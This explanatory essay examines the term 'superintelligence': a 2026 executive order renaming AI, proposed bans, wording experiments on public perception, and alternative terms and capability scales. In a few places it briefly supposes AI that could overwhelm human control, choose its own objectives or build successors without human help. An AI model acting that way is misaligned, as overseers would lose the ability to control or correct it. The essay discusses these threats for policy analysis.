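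OpenAI once had a board whose job was to put humanity's interests ahead of investors'. The closest thing to a test of that arrangement came in November 2023, when the board fired chief executive Sam Altman. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. OpenAI's 2026 proposal for limits on superintelligence does not specify who would check compliance.

The adjectives also change what "superintelligence" means. A system that only diagnoses illness doesn't meet Bostrom's definition, however far it outdoes doctors. Microsoft uses the word for something closer to Drexler's services. That isn't dishonest, and a system with limits may well be better to build, but a company that calls it "superintelligence" makes a more modest project sound grander by associating it with the larger idea.

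### How the US government renamed AI

On September 22, 2026, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that Trump disliked "artificial" because it made the technology sound fake. Trump then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" received 65% of more than 50,000 votes. The order that followed cites no other consultation.

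Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on September 29. The order requires the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. It also states that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms in any applicable setting (quoted in Inside the Suits, *The government stops saying AI*, 2026). The official reason is that today's systems do much more than imitate parts of human intelligence.

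The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that statutes, existing regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording until someone amends them. The executive order defines “super intelligence” by referring to the definition of artificial intelligence already in US law. That definition covers any machine-based system that can pursue objectives set by people by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. This includes an email program's spam filter and software that suggests the next film.

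The order also gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until November 28, to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence and say whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. By early December there was no public sign of a draft, and Newsweek was still giving the old definition on December 6. A draft may still exist, because Kratsios has to send it to the president but need not publish it. Wiley expects the definition to reflect Kratsios's speech to the UN Security Council on September 23, where he argued against new international bodies that might hold back innovation. If so, the definition could matter far more than the name, because it would help settle which systems existing and future laws cover.

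Others refused to adopt the new term. On September 30 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence" whatever "rebranded or different terminology" the federal government used. Trump has called people who still use the old term "the enemy". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, who guaranteed that from 2027 Congress would not use "SI" for AI in general. He made an exception for the most advanced language models, if they meet or nearly meet what he called "the high bar of super intelligence". He objects that the federal order applies the word for a threshold to everything below it as well.

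Agencies have mostly complied, but inconsistently. Giella found that a State Department page about supply chains calls the project a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but uses "AI" four times further down. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", yet half of the 12 projects on one of its lists have "AI" in their names. Three days after the order, the White House website still included the promise to "Lead the World in AI". Inside the Suits points out that none of this breaks the order, which sets no date for the change.

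Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the renaming as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". The timing only loosely supports a connection with those calls. On September 23, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, but Trump had used the new name at the UN the day before, so their announcement can't have prompted it. Campaigners had been calling for restrictions for weeks, however, and Trump may have had them in mind. His own explanation, that "artificial" sounds fake, is enough to account for the change without any plan to weaken opposition.

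The guest list is better evidence of whom the government was working with. Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the order followed a White House summit where technology executives signed a separate accord. Stanciuc names the six people whose signatures appeared with Trump's: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. No warehouse worker or content moderator signed it. Political Wire links to a Deadline report that Trump praised the accord as "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. The companies have since made a real concession by agreeing to hire outside auditors by the end of December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

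### The people who want to ban it

The political critique holds that talk of superintelligence mainly serves the companies, but this does not easily explain why their fiercest opponents, a large group, also rely on it.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably. Its signatories ranged from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. O'Sullivan fears that people who accept AGI as inevitable will stop asking whether anyone should build it. The signatories raise that question about superintelligence, and the prohibition they call for would make no sense if superintelligence were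 inevitable.

Sanders and Casar went further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would make the ban permanent and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Sanders has campaigned against corporate power for decades, so it would be hard to argue that he speaks for Silicon Valley.

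O'Sullivan's position is closer to theirs than his tone suggests. The democratic measures he recommends include rules requiring developers to show that a system is safe before they release it, and international agreements to limit the most dangerous research. He could still object, correctly, that a ban on a future machine does nothing for someone working in an Amazon warehouse today. But a department that polices the industry could help that worker if Congress gave it the power.

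The two texts also define superintelligence differently. The statement describes it as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This is close to Bostrom's definition but stricter, since a system has to outperform the best specialists as well as people in general. The definition describes what the signatories fear well enough, but it would have two problems as a law. An AI that was superhuman at hacking and weapons design could escape the ban because it was bad at tasks such as reading clocks. Inspectors could also confirm that a system met the definition only by testing it after someone had built it.

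The bill tries to solve both problems by also outlawing systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to a November 2026 article in the libertarian magazine Reason. A list of traits lets the authorities act earlier and doesn't require a total score for intelligence. But it may also cover systems already in use, an objection Reason made in its headline, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. In the same month, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Inspectors could look for that activity without deciding how intelligent a system is. They would still have to decide how much help from AI counts, because AI already writes much of the leading companies' code.

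### One name for a spam filter and a forbidden machine

By the end of 2026, Americans could meet the word in at least four senses. Two simple cases show how far apart these are.

| Use of the word | Does a spam filter count? | Does a system that beats doctors at diagnosis, and does nothing else, count? |
|---|---|---|
| The executive order | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft's "medical superintelligence" | No | Yes |
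| Lieu's "high bar" | No | No |
| The *Statement on Superintelligence* | No | No |

The spelling is supposed to distinguish Trump's term, which is two capitalized words, from the industry's, which is usually one lowercase word, but the two sound the same. The White House has launched a competition that invites children to explore "super intelligence", while a senator wants Congress to outlaw superintelligence. People who know the history can make sense of both, but a parent who doesn't might reasonably be confused about what the school is teaching.

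Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, notes that the president took over an existing term of art. The old sense let people say briefly that they approved of some AI and opposed another kind. Many voters could hold the position "I'm in favour of AI but against superintelligence", but in the government's vocabulary it is close to a contradiction. A pollster who asks whether Congress should ban superintelligence will now get some answers about machines that outthink humanity and others about spam filters. This confusion helps opponents of a ban, whether or not anyone planned it, because a proposal to forbid one kind of system sounds much more extreme if the word covers them all.

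Lawyers have a related problem. Dickey writes in *AI by any other name?* that the order creates a terminology challenge for companies' AI governance programmes. A firm in Los Angeles may soon have to answer a federal agency's questions about its SI and a state agency's questions about its AI, even though both terms refer to the same chatbot. The firm can handle that with a note in its compliance manual. A statute banning superintelligence would need more careful drafting, to make clear that the ban didn't cover everything the executive branch calls by that name.

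The order's definition may also be too narrow, because it covers only systems that pursue objectives people have set. Many supporters of a ban most fear a machine that chooses its own objectives, and a court reading the definition strictly might decide that such a machine is not Super Intelligence.

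## Does the choice of word change what people expect, and would another word do better?

Researchers can test Sinha's claim that the vocabulary of AI misdirects public concern by describing the same system in different words to randomly chosen groups, then comparing what the groups expect of it. Several teams have done this with "AI" and with humanlike descriptions. No published experiment seems to vary the word "superintelligence" itself, so the evidence comes from similar terms.

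### "AI", "algorithm" or "computer"?

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, ran two online experiments, mostly with people in Britain. In the first, 397 people each saw one of ten terms and rated statements about it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings for five of the terms:

| Term | Humanlike | Controllable | Capable |
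|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.39 | 3.52 | 4.01 |
| Algorithm | 1.97 | 3.69 | 3.74 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 1.93 | 3.43 | 3.44 |
| Computer program | 1.76 | 3.91 | 4.10 |
| Computer | 1.65 | 4.22 | 4.23 |

"Artificial intelligence" had the highest humanlike score of all ten terms. The score was still below 3, so on average people disagreed with statements that AI has, for example, intentions or a mind of its own. Controllability scores for "artificial intelligence" and "computer" differed by about one standard deviation, a large effect for a change of name.

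However, participants saw only the term, with no description of a system, so they may have pictured different things. Someone who reads "computer" and thinks of a laptop is right that people can control it. The result is therefore partly due to differences in what the terms mean, and only partly due to a name changing how people see the same system.

The same people also judged whether the system they had in mind would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, including forecasting the weather and diagnosing mental illness. The system's name made no significant difference to these judgements. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison may have led people to think of every system as "not a human". The finding is relevant to "superintelligence", which implies doing better than humans, but none of the ten terms tested had that implication.

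In the second experiment, 622 participants read about an employee called Chris and a decision made by a manager or by a system with one of six names. In one version, the system judged Chris's work from recorded calls with customers. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the system averaged 2.48 when it was called "artificial intelligence" and 3.67 when it was called a "sophisticated statistical model". In the other version, the system told Chris which machine part to check, and trust was slightly lower for the statistical model (4.60) than for artificial intelligence (4.94).

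The same change of name raised trust for one job and lowered it for the other. The job affected trust more than the name did, since trust in "artificial intelligence" was about 2.5 points higher for assigning work than for judging it. If people respond to "superintelligence" as they do to these terms, the word may reassure them when they are waiting for a diagnosis but alarm them when they vote.

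### Who gets the credit or blame?

In 2018 Christie's sold a portrait made with AI for $432,500. Christie's said an artificial intelligence had created it, although a group of artists had chosen the image and other people had written the code. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment based on the case, with about 320 people. Some read about an AI that an artist used as a tool, and others about an AI that was itself an artist.

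People who read about the AI artist held the AI more responsible for the outcome, by about 0.3 standard deviations. They held the human artist less responsible by about 0.4 and the technologist who developed the AI more responsible by a similar amount. When they divided the money from a sale or a fine, the human artist's share shifted by about 0.6 standard deviations. These are small to moderate effects.

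The results only partly support the worry that humanlike language hides the people behind a system. When the AI was described in humanlike terms, the person using it became less prominent, but the developer became more prominent. Epstein and colleagues point out that the two stories differed in what the AI did as well as in how it was described, so the experiment can't separate the effects of those differences.

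In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) made a narrower change in wording. They asked 122 students about a chatbot called Dr. A.I., whose advice had put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, the chatbot "made an error when it recommended" a dangerous cure. In the other, it "generated" a recommendation. On a scale up to 100, the students rated the AI's responsibility at an average of 50 and 49, respectively, and the company's at 72 and 69.

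Petersen and Almor found a difference only when they took the students' experience with AI into account. Those with little experience blamed the AI more when it was the subject of the sentence. In the same analysis, this wording reduced blame for the company, although the simple averages went slightly the other way. This is only weak evidence that this wording reduces blame for companies, and it more strongly suggests that any such effect is small.

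### Humanlike wording and wider beliefs

A story about one error may not change what someone expects of AI in general. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent test of whether wording does. The researchers gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films and products. Half of these readers got a version that used humanlike language. For example, the humanlike version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". A separate group read unedited articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. After excluding people who did badly on a reading test, the researchers had 815 responses.

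They compared people's answers before and after reading on 13 measures, including who is responsible for harm, whether AI will replace workers and whether humans might lose control. When they combined the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured little or no effect of humanlike wording on 12 of the 13 measures. The result for the other measure, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive. In an earlier experiment with 954 people, *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) also found that participants were no more likely overall to trust products with humanlike descriptions.

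The articles about catastrophe made their 97 readers much more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The questions about testing differed before and after reading, which may account for some of the drop in confidence. The readers also began to describe a chatbot in more humanlike terms. This suggests that alarm can lead people to use humanlike language, whereas critics usually treat such language as a cause of alarm.

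For language models alone, the test of whether humanlike wording affects fear of losing control was inconclusive. Even the articles about catastrophe had no clear effect on this measure, so it may not be sensitive enough to detect a real change. Hou and colleagues also acknowledge that the study can't rule out effects that build up over years. Reading the word "superintelligence" many times might shape a person's expectations in ways that a single session can't.

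### The metaphors people choose

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and collected nearly 12,000 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. The most common comparisons were to a tool and a brain, at about 10% each, followed by a search engine at 9%. About 2% of people compared AI to a living thing that grows and spreads, and 1% to a god. Few people in those years seem to have thought first of a superior being when they heard "AI", but the survey did not ask about superintelligence.

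To track changes, the researchers used a language model to judge whether "he" or "she" fitted each metaphor better than "it". "He is a teacher" is likelier than "It is a teacher", so that metaphor counts as humanlike. The share of humanlike metaphors rose by 34% over the period. Metaphors also became warmer, but the competence they implied fell by 8%. People were increasingly likely to see AI as a friend or an assistant, which is quite different from seeing it as a successor.

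People who compared AI to a god tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it less. These are survey results, so they can't show that the metaphors affected trust. Someone who already finds a chatbot helpful may well choose a flattering comparison. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which metaphors did change people's views on crime. People who read about crime as a virus were more inclined to support rehabilitation, while those who read about it as a beast preferred punishment.

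### The word or the answer options?

Poll results on what people expect also depend on the answers offered. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five US surveys about AI. Pew offered a middle answer between "more concerned than excited" and the reverse. In 2026, 37% of people chose it, while 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55% said harm while 34% said good.

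AI therefore looks almost four times as popular in one poll as in the other. The questions also differ, and someone may feel uneasy about a technology she expects to do good. But all five surveys found more people negative than positive, so that result doesn't depend on one set of answers.

Pew also changed the wording of its question over time. In 2021 it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", and concerned people outnumbered excited ones by about two to one. By 2026 it asked about "artificial intelligence (AI)", and the ratio was more than five to one. The new wording may account for a little of the rise, since people consider a "computer program" easier to control than "artificial intelligence". It is unlikely to account for most of the rise, because AI itself changed enormously in those five years.

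Support for a policy can depend even more on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) covers a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. *The AI Safety Majority*, the institute's online summary, reports that 21% chose a ban on more powerful systems when the alternative was mandatory safety standards, but 63% chose a temporary ban over no regulation. The two results are consistent if voters like standards best and no regulation least. A campaigner could cite the first figure to claim that the public rejects a ban, or the second to claim that it supports one.

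People can also fear superintelligence without hearing the word. In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that "future AI systems" could threaten human survival, and 73% were somewhat or very concerned. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 49% of people expected "expert-level" AI within two years and the same share expected "superhuman" AI within five. The institute's two questions were about different levels of ability, so they don't show how either term affects people's answers.

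A pollster could test whether the word changes what people expect by asking half of a sample about "superintelligence" and the other half about "AI that greatly outperforms people at almost every mental task", with the same answer choices for both. Since the government has renamed AI, a third version with "super intelligence" would be worth adding.

### Four tests for another term

The experiments suggest that a new name alone would do little to change public opinion, but it could still help people who write tests, forecasts or laws. They need an understandable term for something measurable, one that identifies the dangerous cases and isn't defined by comparison with humans. "Strange intelligence" and "really powerful optimization process" avoid ranking AI on a human scale, but neither sets a threshold for danger.

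The grant-maker Open Philanthropy used the term **transformative AI** for AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because the definition depends on effects, the AI doesn't have to resemble a person or beat one at chess. But the term doesn't distinguish good effects from bad, so it covers an AI that ends disease as well as one that ends democracy. People also can't confirm a transformation until it is under way, which is too late for a law meant to prevent it.

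Some writers on AI safety use the term **overwhelming superintelligence** for AI that could outthink all of humanity combined. They want to distinguish it from AI that is merely better than any one person, which they think people might be able to control. The term conveys the danger well, but nobody could safely test whether a system qualified, and whether people were overwhelmed would depend on their defences as well as on the AI's intelligence. The term also leaves out systems that are dangerous for other reasons, such as an AI that could quickly build an overwhelming one, or a million moderately superhuman agents working together.

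LeCun and three colleagues propose the term **superhuman adaptable intelligence**. They say a good definition must be achievable, consistent and possible to assess, and they fault OpenAI's definition of AGI because testers would need an ever-growing list of tasks. They would instead measure how fast a system learns new tasks. This has an advantage for safety, because a test of present skills would miss a system that can't yet hack but could learn to in an afternoon.

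Measuring speed of learning still requires a list of tasks and a way to combine the results. Suppose one system learns chess in an hour and contract law in 100 hours, while another takes ten hours for each. The second system is about five times as fast by the ordinary average (10 hours against 50.5), but the two are equal by the geometric mean, the square root of the two times multiplied together, which is 10 hours for both. Goldfeder and colleagues reject human performance as a benchmark, but their definition still uses humans as a yardstick.

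**Graded levels** replace one threshold with several. The *Levels of AGI* framework, which Krakauer describes, separates how well a system does a task from how many tasks it can do. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, puts more weight on what a system can do unaided. His scale starts with fixed office automation at level 0, reaches full AGI at level 4 and continues to superintelligence. It combines ten scores, including planning, memory and autonomy. The raw autonomy score is the number of actions a system takes without interruption, divided by some maximum.

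Chojecki combines the ten scores with a geometric mean, so that a strength can't fully make up for a serious weakness. With equal weights, a system that scores 1 on nine of them and 0 on the tenth has an ordinary average of 0.9 but a geometric mean of 0. He also measures how much a system's abilities grow for each unit of resources it decides to use to improve itself, which is directly relevant to an intelligence explosion.

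Levels are easy to explain and give legislators a threshold. But they again rank AI on a single scale, and a low level may not be safe. A program that takes no action by itself could still give a terrorist instructions for making a virus. Levels also compare AI with humans again, since the top mark on a test may be the score of an expert team. Chojecki's ratings of current systems rest on synthetic experiments, which illustrate the method but don't test it.

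**Ability profiles** give a separate score for each kind of thinking. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult, and divides this into ten abilities worth 10 points each. GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100, up from 27 for GPT-4. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories.

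Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90 and be unable to remember the previous day. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, makes the same complaint about equal weights, which let speed make up for missing memory. The profile avoids this problem and shows an engineer what to fix, but it gives a legislator no threshold and shows little about whether a system acts on its own. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that definitions of this type don't make clear whether performing well when prompted is enough.

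A profile whose scores stop at human level also can't measure superintelligence. GPT-5 already scored 10 out of 10 in mathematics, so its successors could not score higher, even though AI has since solved research problems.

| Term | Can it be measured? | Does it avoid a human yardstick? | Does it pick out dangerous cases? | Will people understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Only with an agreed list of domains | No | Some of them | Roughly, but it now has several meanings |
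| Transformative AI | Mostly after the event | Yes | No | Roughly |
| Overwhelming superintelligence | Not safely | No | Only the most extreme | Yes |
| Superhuman adaptable intelligence | Partly | No | Some of them | With an explanation |
| Graded levels of autonomy | Yes, with agreed tests | Partly | Loss of control, but not misuse | Yes |
| Ability profile | Yes | No | No | Mainly experts |

None of these terms passes all four tests. It may be better for laws to name the dangerous abilities directly. Hendrycks and colleagues list such abilities separately because they could arrive before or after AGI. "Cyberwarfare AI", for instance, can plan and carry out complex attacks on power grids, banks or defence networks. "Pandemic AI" can engineer and produce a new pathogen that could cause a pandemic, and "recursive AI" can create more advanced AI without any human help.

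These names describe what a system could do, not how its mind compares with a person's. Inspectors could test for each ability separately, although they would have to avoid causing the harm they were testing for. Legislators could set different rules for each, such as tight security for a model that can design viruses and a limit on unsupervised research for one that can build its own successor. The list can't include a danger nobody has thought of, which is a reason to keep a broad word such as "superintelligence" as well.
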